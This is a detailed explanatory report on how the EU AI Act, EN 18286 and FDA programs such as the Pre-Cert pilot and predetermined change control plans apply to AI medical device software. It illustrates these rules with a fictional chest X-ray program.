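The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. *MDCG 2025-6*, a joint FAQ by the committee of national device authorities and the EU's AI Board, explains how this applies to medical devices (MDCG, 2025). An AI device is high-risk under Article 6(1) if the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it, and the MDR also requires a notified body to assess the device.

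The second condition ties the AI Act to the MDR's risk classes. The fictional X-ray program needs a notified body even in class IIa, so it is high-risk. A class I program is not high-risk if its developer can declare the program's conformity without a notified body. So if the MDR reform moves some software down to class I, that software will also drop out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. High-risk status does not change a device's class, however, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out.

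The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. On an X-ray machine, the definition would cover a feature that sets the radiation dose but not one that suggests file names.

### What Article 17 adds to ISO 13485

Article 17 lists 13 elements that the quality management system of a developer of high-risk AI must contain. The Digital Omnibus did not change that list, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company that follows ISO 13485 already has many of these elements in place.

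| Article 17 asks for | What ISO 13485 covers | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| A regulatory compliance strategy, including how to manage modifications | Control of design changes, but no written strategy (the MDR does ask for one) | The AI Act's assessment procedure and its test for a modified system |
| Data management, from acquisition to retention | Control of records and suppliers, with nothing specific to training data | Procedures for collecting, labeling, filtering and storing data |
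| Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | Verification and validation of the design | A testing schedule that continues after development ends |
| Risk management | Required, mainly for harm to health | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Feedback, complaints and reports to regulators | Monitoring of compliance with the Act, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |
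| An accountability framework | Documented responsibilities and authority | Responsibilities for all 13 items, including data |

Data management is the largest gap. Under ISO 13485, an auditor can examine the X-ray company's training images only through general clauses on design, records and purchasing. Article 17 requires procedures for managing the data themselves, and Article 10 requires the data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the program's purpose. The 400 skin folds that earlier readers had labeled as collapsed lungs would be a fault under Article 10 even if no hospital had complained.

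Article 17 requires the company to decide how often it will repeat its tests, whereas it could satisfy the design clauses of ISO 13485 by validating version 1.1 once before release. A program that loses accuracy when a hospital buys new X-ray machines needs this repeat testing. The article sets no minimum frequency, so an auditor can only hold the company to the interval it chose or argue that the interval is too long.

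Many companies would have to rewrite their job descriptions to meet the accountability requirement, even though it resembles one in ISO 13485. Their documents name who approves a design and who handles complaints, but may not name who is responsible for the quality of the data labels or who decides when a model has drifted enough to need retraining.

The Act lets small companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this option from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises, and it required the Commission to write guidelines on which parts qualify. Device developers may gain little from this option, because the MDR still requires them to have a full quality system.

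### One system, one file, one assessment

A developer that already has a quality system under another EU law does not need a second one for the AI Act. Article 17(3) lets it add the Act's requirements to the existing system, and the MDCG expects device companies to do so in its guidance. Emergo by UL (2025), a regulatory consultancy, summarized the guidance as not requiring separate systems or technical documentation. Article 11 goes further and requires a single set of technical documentation covering both laws.

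The X-ray company would write one new procedure for data, extend its risk file to cover unequal performance between groups of patients, and revise its version policy. It would keep one set of internal audits and one management review. The combined system still has to cover both laws in full, as OpenRegulatory stresses, so an auditor can fault the company under the AI Act for an omission that the MDR would allow. The guidance is not binding, and the dates it gives predate the Omnibus.

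Article 43 makes the check part of the assessment that device law already requires. The original wording included the Act's technical requirements in that assessment but did not mention Article 17, so it was unclear whether notified bodies had to examine the AI parts of a quality system. The Omnibus now requires them to do so, and describes the change as a technical correction.

The article also applies several provisions of Annex VII of the Act. The notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data if its assessment requires it. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after other means have failed. If the application fails because of the training data, the developer must retrain the model before applying again. The notified body must also audit the quality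 system periodically after approval.

A notified body that doubts a validation report for AI software will therefore have the right to the data and a duty to test. As in the PIP case, however, it must have doubts before either applies.

A notified body will also need staff who can assess AI. The Omnibus created a list of codes defining what each notified body may assess, with separate codes for AI that processes images, generative AI and other technologies. A notified body for devices can assess AI under its existing designation if authorities have already checked its independence and AI competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. A single application can cover both laws if the device law provides for this.

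### Changes planned at the first assessment

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the intended purpose. A developer can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning the change in the initial one. Under the same article, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical file. The X-ray program stays fixed between releases, so its developer would rely on the general definition.

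Under Annex IV, the developer's file must describe in detail the planned changes and their effect on performance, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The developer must also include the planned changes in the instructions for use it gives hospitals.

Suppose the X-ray company wrote in its first file that it would retrain the model on images from new makes of machine, keep the same architecture and purpose, and release a new version only if it caught at least 90% of small collapses with a specificity of at least 95%. Version 1.1, which caught 92% with a specificity of 95.3%, would fall within the plan if the company retrained it in that way. Version 1.2, with a specificity of 93%, would fall outside it. So would a version that also flagged fluid around the lung, however accurate, because the purpose would have changed. A sentence such as "the company will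 improve the model periodically" would probably not cover any changes, since the notified body could not have assessed them.

This rule applies only to the AI Act's requirements, and the MDR's rules on reporting and approving changes still apply. FDA has a more developed method for authorizing changes in advance through product review.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in organizations that develop, supply or use it. Outside auditors certify organizations against the standard. Each organization sets its own objectives and chooses controls from a list, giving reasons for any it leaves out. A hospital that only buys AI could be certified. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within the scope the organization chose, but it does not show that the organization meets Article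 17 of the AI Act, and a notified body has no duty to accept it as proof.

EN 18286 is the European standard written for Article 17. The European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, adopted the final text in July, following the draft *prEN 18286* (2025). Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the regulation, a narrower idea than satisfying customers or meeting the company's own goals.

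On October 14 the European Commission cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation matters more than any certificate because developers who follow the standard are now presumed to meet Article 17, to the extent that the standard covers it. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law.

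A company gains the presumption of conformity by applying EN 18286. A private certificate would be evidence that it does so, but the notified body must still assess the quality system and can find that the company does not follow its own documents. The presumption also does not cover the model, so a developer could apply EN 18286 faultlessly and still sell a program that fails the Act's accuracy requirements.

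The standard is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so a device company will need it alongside ISO 13485. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. Until those exist, each company has to work out for itself how to combine the requirements.

### The dates now in force

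| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on fitting the Act's risk and quality duties into existing systems |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit duties already covered by device law |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 17, start for AI devices |
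| August 2, 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on sale earlier and have not changed |

A program on sale before August 2, 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the X-ray company launches version 1.0 in 2027 and retrains it in 2029, the retraining could make all of those duties apply at once. The company could not easily argue that it had planned the change at the first assessment, because there would have been no assessment under the AI Act. As with older devices under the MDR, this gives developers an incentive to leave a mediocre model unchanged. The 2030 deadline limits this incentive for programs intended for public authorities, which may include many publicly run hospitals.

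Systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the duties start on December 2, 2027. A program that sorts X-rays in an emergency department might also belong on that list. Under the Omnibus, such a device follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the text does not plainly state which of the two dates applies. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

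### The dispute over Section B

Annex I of the Act sorts EU product laws into two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws. They apply to products under Section B laws, which cover vehicles and aviation among others, only if the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. Medical devices are in Section A, and the Omnibus kept them there.

The European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements into sector laws, but the Council's preference for parallel duties prevailed, MedTech Europe reported in May. Only machinery moved to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The device industry then turned to the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR, which would also move devices to Section B. If it passes, the high-risk requirements will apply to devices only where a later Commission act requires it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes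 changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements, including those of Article 17, to the machinery law through acts that apply by August 2, 2028. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes the proposal as letting the Commission keep the power to adopt such acts for devices, without requiring it to do so. If the Commission did nothing, it would breach its legal duty on machinery, while AI devices would have no AI-specific high-risk requirements.

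Device makers want a single set of rules. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that Parliament's approach would give manufacturers legal certainty, notified bodies clear criteria, and patients assurance that AI tools meet robust requirements throughout their life. The size of the companies gives this argument some support. According to the European Commission's proposal, small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the European industry, and most of them have fewer than 50 employees. For a firm of that size, working out how two long laws fit together is a burden even if it ends up with one quality manual.

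Notified bodies are divided. The Norwegian body DNV called closer alignment of the two laws a "real opportunity" to streamline assessments, Medical Device Network reported. DNV also said that its capacity was already stretched, but that building AI skills now would improve its assessments later. After Parliament's health committee voted on the MDR reform in December, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would also lose assessment work under such exemptions, though DNV has the same commercial interest and still favors alignment.

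Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, opposed the similar plan in Parliament. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into the MDR would not close the gap. The consumer group ANEC has supported the substance of the duties, saying in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 means stronger safeguards for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Device developers could ignore that standard if Article 17 no longer applied to them.

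The law already addresses much of the duplication that device makers complain about. It allows one quality system, requires one technical file, and provides for one assessment. The Omnibus also instructs the Commission to limit any AI Act duty for which device law gives equal or better protection. That approach removes overlaps one at a time and leaves the other duties in force, whereas Section B would remove all the duties and rely on the Commission to restore the useful ones. Patients would lose most from the removal of the rules on training data and the notified body's right to test the model itself, because the MDR has no direct equivalent of either.

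Neither side has results to cite, because no device developer has yet had to comply. Until Parliament and the Council agree on the MDR reform, companies must prepare for 2028 without knowing whether the duties will still apply. For the X-ray company, the data procedure is the safest place to start, since FDA requests much of the same information in its draft guidance on AI devices.

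## The FDA pilot that tried to certify developers, 2017 to 2022

In Europe, a notified body audits the company in addition to reviewing its technical files. From 2017 to 2022, FDA explored a different arrangement, the Software Precertification Program (Pre-Cert), in which a company that was evaluated favorably would get a shorter review of its software, or none. FDA never certified a company under the program, and it ended the pilot in September 2022 after deciding that the plan was not practical under existing law.

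FDA tried certifying developers because software changes quickly. The agency estimated that hardware makers change their devices every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months. A system that reviews each significant change before release therefore suits hardware better than software.

The pilot began in July 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019). FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), version 1.0 of the agency's "working model", sets out the plan. The plan covered only software that performs a medical function without being part of a physical device. That would include the fictional X-ray program but not the software inside an infusion pump.

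### How certification would have worked

The plan had four parts: an appraisal of the company, a decision on whether its product needed review, a shortened review if it did, and monitoring after release.

The appraisal would test the company against five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. The last meant looking for problems and users' needs without waiting for complaints. Twelve more practical topics, such as risk management, change control, suppliers and validation, came under the principles. Most of these topics overlap with ISO 13485, and FDA intended to accept compliance with that standard as part of the evidence.

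FDA did not want the appraisal to be an audit, however. A team would spend two to five days with the company, talk to its engineers and clinical staff, and study its key performance indicators, the figures it used to judge its own work. Each company would choose its own indicators and targets. In one of FDA's examples, a company counts the bugs that return because of version-management mistakes, to help assess its change control. Another tracks how quickly it gets changes to market and whether users like its new features. The X-ray company could do well on both of those measures even if its program missed collapsed lungs.

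FDA proposed two levels of certification. Level 1 was for companies that met all five principles but had little or no experience selling medical software. Level 2 also required a proven record. The company's level and the product's risk would determine how much FDA reviewed. FDA took its four risk types from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The types depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences care.

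| Risk type | Typical uses | First version | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnosing or treating a critical condition | Short review | Short review | No review |
| III | Triage for a critical condition; diagnosing or treating a serious one | Short review | Level 1: short review. Level 2: no review | No review |
| II | Triage for a serious condition; diagnosing or treating a minor one | Level 1: short review. Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
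| I | Triage for a minor condition; background information on a serious one | No review | No review | No review |

A collapsed lung can kill quickly, so the X-ray program would probably be type III, and version 1.0 would get a short review at either level. Version 1.1, with its retrained model and lower threshold, would presumably be a major change, though FDA had not yet decided what counted as one. A Level 1 company would need a short review for it, but a Level 2 company could release it to hospitals without review. If the company described the condition as "serious" instead of "critical", the program would become type II and version 1.1 would need no review at either level. The company would propose the risk type, and FDA staff would confirm it.

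In the short review, FDA would skip documents that mainly describe how a company develops software, because the appraisal had covered that. Reviewers would still examine the hazard analysis, the labeling, the cybersecurity threats, the clinical data and the validation of the product's performance. They might do some of this by watching a demonstration or reviewing test logs on a shared screen.

Monitoring was supposed to make up for what reviewers no longer saw before release. Companies would report their indicators to FDA at intervals, perhaps quarterly, and explain anything unusual. The agency did not intend to publish these reports but planned to post a description of each product and its performance. A merger, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring safety problem could lead to another appraisal.

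Regular reporting would have given FDA a steadier view of a developer than its ordinary inspections, which may be years apart. If iRhythm had sent FDA a quarterly count of heart patches that reached their alert limit, the agency might have seen the problem before 2022. But iRhythm would have had to choose that count as an indicator, and it regarded the limit as a design feature.

### Two tests, one of them unfinished

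FDA certified nobody during the tests, and every product still went through ordinary review. In the first test, the agency looked back at submissions it had already decided to see whether an appraisal could have replaced some of the software documents. In the second, it worked with volunteers filing new De Novo requests. FDA assembled a "mock" package for a product from the appraisal and the short review, then compared the result with that of the real De Novo review to see whether the smaller package was enough to judge a device reasonably safe and effective.

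According to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), reviewers in the retrospective test could work with a bare statement that the company was certified, provided that nobody expected them to examine the basis for it. They could also work with a detailed appraisal report, which they could read with the particular device in mind. Summaries of intermediate length were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves, probably because the summaries had too little detail to settle those questions.

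Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, pointed out that writing a detailed report may take as much work as writing the documents it replaces. Only a certificate without a detailed report would therefore clearly save effort, but reviewers would have to trust the appraisal completely.

FDA also compared real packages with mock ones in which it had hidden some of the software documents. Reviewers differed in which hidden documents they needed to reach a comparable decision, according to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020). Unless reviewers agree on which documents they need, nobody can determine which ones an appraisal could replace. The reviews did show that the documents connecting the clinical evaluation and the software's performance with its intended use were indispensable.

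FDA changed how it appraised companies during the pilot. The first mock appraisals took three or four days on site. During the pandemic, FDA asked companies to send evidence in advance and held discussions remotely. In 2020 it considered this a viable alternative to a visit. By 2022 it still valued remote appraisals but acknowledged that the visits had gone into considerably more depth.

FDA never completed the prospective test as planned, after concluding that the De Novo comparison was not the best way to test the program. Its final report did not give the number of devices compared or the share for which the mock and real reviews agreed, so outsiders could not tell from it whether reviewers with less information would have made the same decisions.

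### What FDA learned about appraising a company

The pilot supported some of the idea. FDA learned more from a company's performance data than from its written procedures alone, which fits the experience with iRhythm. The agency also found that information about how a company develops software could be useful in reviewing several of its devices, so the company would not need to resubmit it for each one.

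The trouble started when FDA tried to decide which data to use. From the appraisals, a public workshop, written comments and published research, it collected some 250 indicators. It could sort the common ones into nine categories:

- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and use
- regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change
- releases
- rollbacks to an earlier version
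- services
- security

The 250 measures overlapped heavily, because companies measured similar things under different names and with different formulas. Some of the examples in FDA's appendix would mislead anyone who used them to compare companies. The "user training completeness rate" is the share of help-desk calls caused by poor training, so it goes up as training gets worse. The "deployment failure rate" is a count of failed releases in 30 days, so a company that releases software daily will tend to look worse than one that releases monthly.

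None of the nine categories covered diagnostic accuracy. "Data quality" mostly concerned keeping stored data intact and secure, and would not reveal that a student had labeled the X-rays. Regression tests would show that version 1.1 did worse than version 1.0 on images from portable machines only if the company had included such images. The complaint rate depends on what a company counts as a complaint, so a company that disregarded automatic service tickets, as iRhythm did, would score better than one that logged everything.

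FDA had noticed part of this gap by 2020. Companies had plenty of measures of product use and of how quickly they dealt with safety risks, but FDA found it harder to identify measures of benefit to patients' health. The X-ray company can easily log how soon a radiologist opens a flagged image. To learn whether patients did better as a result, it would need records that only the hospital has.

FDA deliberately set no criteria for the appraisals in advance, to avoid fixing the design too early, and used the first ones to find out what it should measure. That was a sensible way to begin, but the results were less specific than regulatory decisions require. The agency concluded that any future program would have to define its criteria beforehand and use specially trained teams. When the pilot ended, FDA had a long list of things to look at in a company but no pass-or-fail standard.

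FDA's most important finding was that an appraisal, however well designed, could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the particular device "for all moderate-risk devices". Read literally, this allows for exceptions, but Lenz took it as confirmation that class II devices need review before sale. FDA was not ready even to name the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The pilot was meant to test the "no review" boxes in the working model, but its results did not support them.

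NeurocareAI's uneven results on Fujifilm and Samsung images show why the clinical part is hard to replace. An appraiser could have confirmed that the company tests its software on several makes of machine, which is a good sign, but only the test results show how well the software performs on each.

FDA suggested a more modest future system, in which an appraisal would cover general facts about a company and reviewers would focus on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters specific to the device.

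### Nine firms, one route and no power to ask

FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. The law requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

No law let FDA certify a company, so it had to build the pilot from powers it already had, including the De Novo route. In a companion to the working model, FDA explained how it could use the special controls that come with a De Novo category. These controls might include parts of the appraisal or a duty to collect data after release, and in return might allow certain changes without a new 510(k).

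But special controls apply to a type of device, whoever makes it, so FDA could not confine the experiment to its volunteers. Suppose the X-ray program had been the first of its kind, and FDA had required its developer to report its performance every quarter. Any competitor that later used the program as a predicate would have had to meet the same control, even if it had never joined the pilot. It would also have had to file a full 510(k).

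FDA also found few devices for the experiment, because products that qualify for De Novo are rare and the pilot could draw on the new products of only a few companies. In the 2025 fiscal year, FDA received 69 De Novo requests and 4,151 510(k) submissions.

FDA could not require participants to provide more than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal of extra information, but each company supplied it in its own form, and the agency struggled to turn it into a method it could repeat across companies.

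### The critics and FDA's reply

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to FDA about the pilot in October 2018. They asked which legal powers the agency was relying on and whether it would need new ones to certify companies outside a pilot. MedTech Dive reported that they also objected that FDA was placing heavy weight on the potential of standards and data collected after sale in order to shorten or eliminate product review.

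FDA told the senators in June 2019 that precertification was critical to smart oversight of a rapidly changing field. MedTech Dive reported that they sent a second letter that October with 18 more questions about the appraisals, the De Novo route and the data from released products. The senators remained concerned about whether the program could adequately protect the public and whether FDA had the authority to run the pilot, according to a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019).

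FDA had a good answer to the senators' criticism of the pilot itself, since every product in the tests still had to pass ordinary review and patients therefore faced no extra risk. The senators were largely right about the program that was supposed to follow. FDA had already conceded in the working model that it might need new powers to carry out the plan fully, and in 2022 it concluded that it did.

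Companies also had doubts about the law. RAPS reported that Camille Vidal of GE Healthcare asked FDA to clarify whether the "no review" path needed additional authority. Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, argues that the senators' first letter diluted the pilot by pushing FDA toward De Novo. FDA published its De Novo plan three months after the letter, which is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

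The plan's benefits also favored large, established companies. Only a company with a proven record could reach Level 2, which had most of the exemptions. FDA wanted the program to suit organizations of any size and opened Level 1 to companies that had never sold a device. Even so, a start-up would have gone through an appraisal and regular reporting to save time on one product, while a company with 30 products could have spread the same effort across all of them. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* makes the related argument that FDA's more recent rules for AI speed up market concentration.

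A more basic objection is that FDA never showed that any of its measures predicts safety. It assumed that companies that consistently apply rigorous processes will produce safe and effective software. This is plausible, and quality regulation as a whole rests on a similar assumption, but the pilot could not test it. FDA observed that participants relied on certain indicators and concluded that these were useful for judging a company. To show that an indicator predicts safety, FDA would have needed companies with poor scores as well as good ones, and records of recalls and injuries over the following several years.

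### Which failures were legal

The FDA stressed in its closing statement, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that a new approach would require a change in the law, but this explains only some of what went wrong.

| Problem | Kind | Would a new law solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only nine companies | Legal | Yes |
| Special controls reached outsiders | Legal | Yes |
| FDA could not demand data | Legal | Yes, but FDA would still have to decide which data to demand |
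| No criteria for passing an appraisal | Measurement | No |
| 250 overlapping indicators | Measurement | Partly, if it imposed common definitions |
| Reviewers needed different information | Measurement | No |
| No evidence that better scores mean safer devices | Measurement | Only by making a larger study possible |

If Congress had passed the necessary law in the fall of 2022, FDA would have had the power to certify developers without knowing which ones deserved it. The legal limits made measurement harder, since nine companies are too few for a study of recalls. But FDA could legally have written criteria for its later appraisals, or sent two teams to the same company to see whether they reached the same verdict. Sending two teams would have cost little and tested whether appraisals were consistent, which a certificate depends on most.

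Lenz noticed another gap. FDA asked for a new law without explaining in any detail what it should contain.

### Proposals since the pilot

In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave FDA the narrower power to approve predetermined change control plans, which apply to a particular device and do not certify the company.

The next obvious opportunity for a broader power is the law on user fees, which device companies pay toward FDA's costs. Congress renews it every five years, after FDA and the industry negotiate the terms. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 does not revive the idea of certifying developers. FDA's fact sheet, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, mentions no certification and describes the agreement as having "no new major initiatives". The agreement would put more money into FDA's digital health center and give developers of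 AI devices earlier contact with reviewers. Congress could still add certification to the bill. FDA's newest experiment with digital devices, the TEMPO pilot, relies on enforcement discretion and does not certify companies either.

Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when Pre-Cert began, argued this year in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He wants the law to regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan in interviews for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

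A teaching hospital can compare a model's output with what later happened to the patients, which gives it a large advantage over the companies in the pilot. If the hospital had built the X-ray program, it could look up every unflagged image from the past month and count the collapsed lungs that radiologists found. That count is close to the measure of health benefit that FDA had trouble finding. But the hospital would be checking its own work, and its results would be weak evidence of how the model performs elsewhere. A framework of this kind would need a clear rule for when a hospital that shares its model with another hospital becomes an ordinary developer.

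Hospitals have also asked for more freedom. In February, the University of California's health system sent the federal health department a letter, *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), proposing "regulatory sandboxes" for AI, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

A proposal on the website of Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, would return to judging the product. It calls on Congress to create a federal office, funded by developer fees, to certify clinical AI that can act on its own. The office would test each system against a performance standard set with help from the bodies that accredit hospitals and doctors' training. Regulators would not have to predict a device's safety from its maker's practices. But each retrained model might need a new test, which is the difficulty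 that prompted Pre-Cert.

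## Predetermined change control plans for AI software

In 2022, after the Pre-Cert pilot, Congress gave FDA the narrower power to authorize predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In a PCCP, the developer lists the changes it expects to make to one device and the tests each change must pass, and FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes later without another submission. The company's quality system then has to carry out the plan, perhaps for years.

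### Which software changes need a new submission

Without a plan, a developer must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers of class III devices generally need FDA's approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns the 510(k) rule into a series of questions. A change normally needs no submission if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity or to return the software to the specification FDA cleared. A change needs a submission if it creates a new risk of serious harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance associated with the intended use. The answers for the fictional X-ray program might look like this.

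| Change | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Patch for a security hole, with no other effect | Record it in the company's files |
| Repair of a bug that made the program skip a file format it was cleared to read | Record it in the company's files |
| Lower flagging threshold | New 510(k), because the program will flag different patients |
| Retraining to catch more small collapses | New 510(k), because better clinical performance is the purpose |
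| Retraining on a few hundred extra images, with no particular goal | Depends on the test results and on how the company reads "significantly" |

Retraining without a particular goal gives the company the most room for judgment. If sensitivity falls by half a percentage point, for example, the company has to decide whether the loss is real and, if so, whether it is significant. It then files its reasoning where no reviewer will see it, though makers of class III devices also list such changes in periodic reports to FDA. At iRhythm, nearly three years passed before investigators read such a decision and disagreed with it. The quality system therefore has to catch every change, assign the decision to someone other than the people who made the change, and preserve enough of the test results for an outsider to check the decision.

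The wait for clearance may influence a company's decision about whether to file. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found a median wait of 151 days for AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. With that wait, a company that retrained its model every quarter and filed for each version would have the next version ready before it could release the last one.

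### What section 515C allows

The 2022 law added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to devices of any kind and does not mention AI. If a change is consistent with an authorized plan, a 510(k) device needs no new submission and a class III device needs no supplement to its approval. FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests, under its authority to set special controls for each new category of device.

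By law, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. If the X-ray company's program misses too many collapsed lungs, a promise to retrain it would not be enough for clearance. FDA may also, but need not, require a plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes, notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for each change.

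Only the version that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could get its own software cleared by matching a version that FDA had not reviewed. The changed version can serve as a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA explains what a plan should contain in guidance that it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance covers review in all three routes to market and includes a decision flowchart (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Its recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignores them has to persuade reviewers that its own approach is as good.

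| Part | What FDA wants to see | The X-ray company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will occur, whether people or software will make them, and whether all sites get the same version | Retrain up to twice a year on images from additional makes of X-ray machine; staff approve each release; every hospital gets the same version |
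| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks set in advance | Three radiologists label each test image; the lower 95% confidence bound for sensitivity must be at least 90% |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes combined | A new version may do worse on images from portable machines, so the protocol tests these separately |

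The protocol has to specify a test for each planned change, so that a reviewer can see what evidence the company will collect for it. It should also define what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift in the incoming images.

For each change, FDA wants the company to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The evidence for version 1.1 would exist, but FDA might not see it until an inspection.

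FDA must refuse a predetermined change control plan for a class III device if the company's manufacturing controls violate the quality regulation. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse a plan on those grounds only under the narrow exception that applies to the clearance itself. In *Small Change*, a 2025 law firm blog article, Baumhardt wondered whether FDA would turn down plans from companies with recent design control violations, as it already discourages such companies from using the shorter Special 510(k).

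Ropes & Gray criticized the guidance for not explaining how design controls apply to a change made under a plan. FDA says they apply, but each company must work out whether every retraining needs a full design review. A cautious company would hold the review, because no FDA reviewer will look at the new version before hospitals use it.

### Changes that do not belong in a plan

The guidance lists three kinds of change that may be suitable. A company can retrain the model on new data of the same type to improve its measured performance. It can extend the inputs, for instance to another make of scanner or a simple variable such as the patient's age. It can also add claims about a group within the population for which FDA cleared the device, once it has enough data on that group.

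A plan cannot include a change to the intended use, and FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is meant for) are too hard to judge in advance. So the X-ray company could not use a plan to start flagging fluid around the lung. If FDA had cleared the program only for adults, the company could not use a plan to add children either.

A plan must also be specific enough to test, so a vague promise to improve the model would fail here, and probably under the AI Act too. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

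FDA will consider plans in which software changes the model without human approval, or in which each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, and it suggests that developers limit how far such updates can go. Local adaptation would make the version record much longer. If 200 hospitals each had their own model, the company would need to keep the weights, test results and release date for every one of them so that it could investigate a missed collapse.

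### Telling hospitals which version they have

After a company updates its software under a plan, FDA's public record still describes the version that reviewers examined. A hospital that looks up the X-ray program might read the test results for version 1.0 while running version 1.3, so it has to rely on the company for current results.

FDA recommends that the company tell users in the labeling that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized plan, because an update may change its performance, inputs or use. As the company makes changes, it should add a description of each one, the supporting data and the device's current performance. The labeling should not describe planned changes that users do not yet have. If the company falsely claims in the labeling to have made a change, FDA may treat the device as misbranded.

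A new version also needs a new unique device identifier if the device must carry one. This helps a hospital match a complaint or recall to the right model, if the hospital records the identifier when it installs the update.

The plan has a title and version number, which FDA cites in its authorization letter. The company's version policy therefore has to track both the software and the plan, and a release record for software version 1.1 should name the plan version that allowed it.

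### When a change departs from the plan

A company must check that a change is listed in its predetermined change control plan and that it has followed the plan's protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases the new version.

If a change is not listed in the plan, the ordinary rule for deciding whether a change needs a submission applies, and the company may still conclude that none is needed. A listed change made without following the plan's protocol will usually need a submission, because plans include only changes that would otherwise have required one. Suppose the protocol requires three radiologists to label the test images, but only one labels them for version 1.1. Even if that version scores well, the release falls outside the plan, because one radiologist's labels may contain errors that inflate the model's score.

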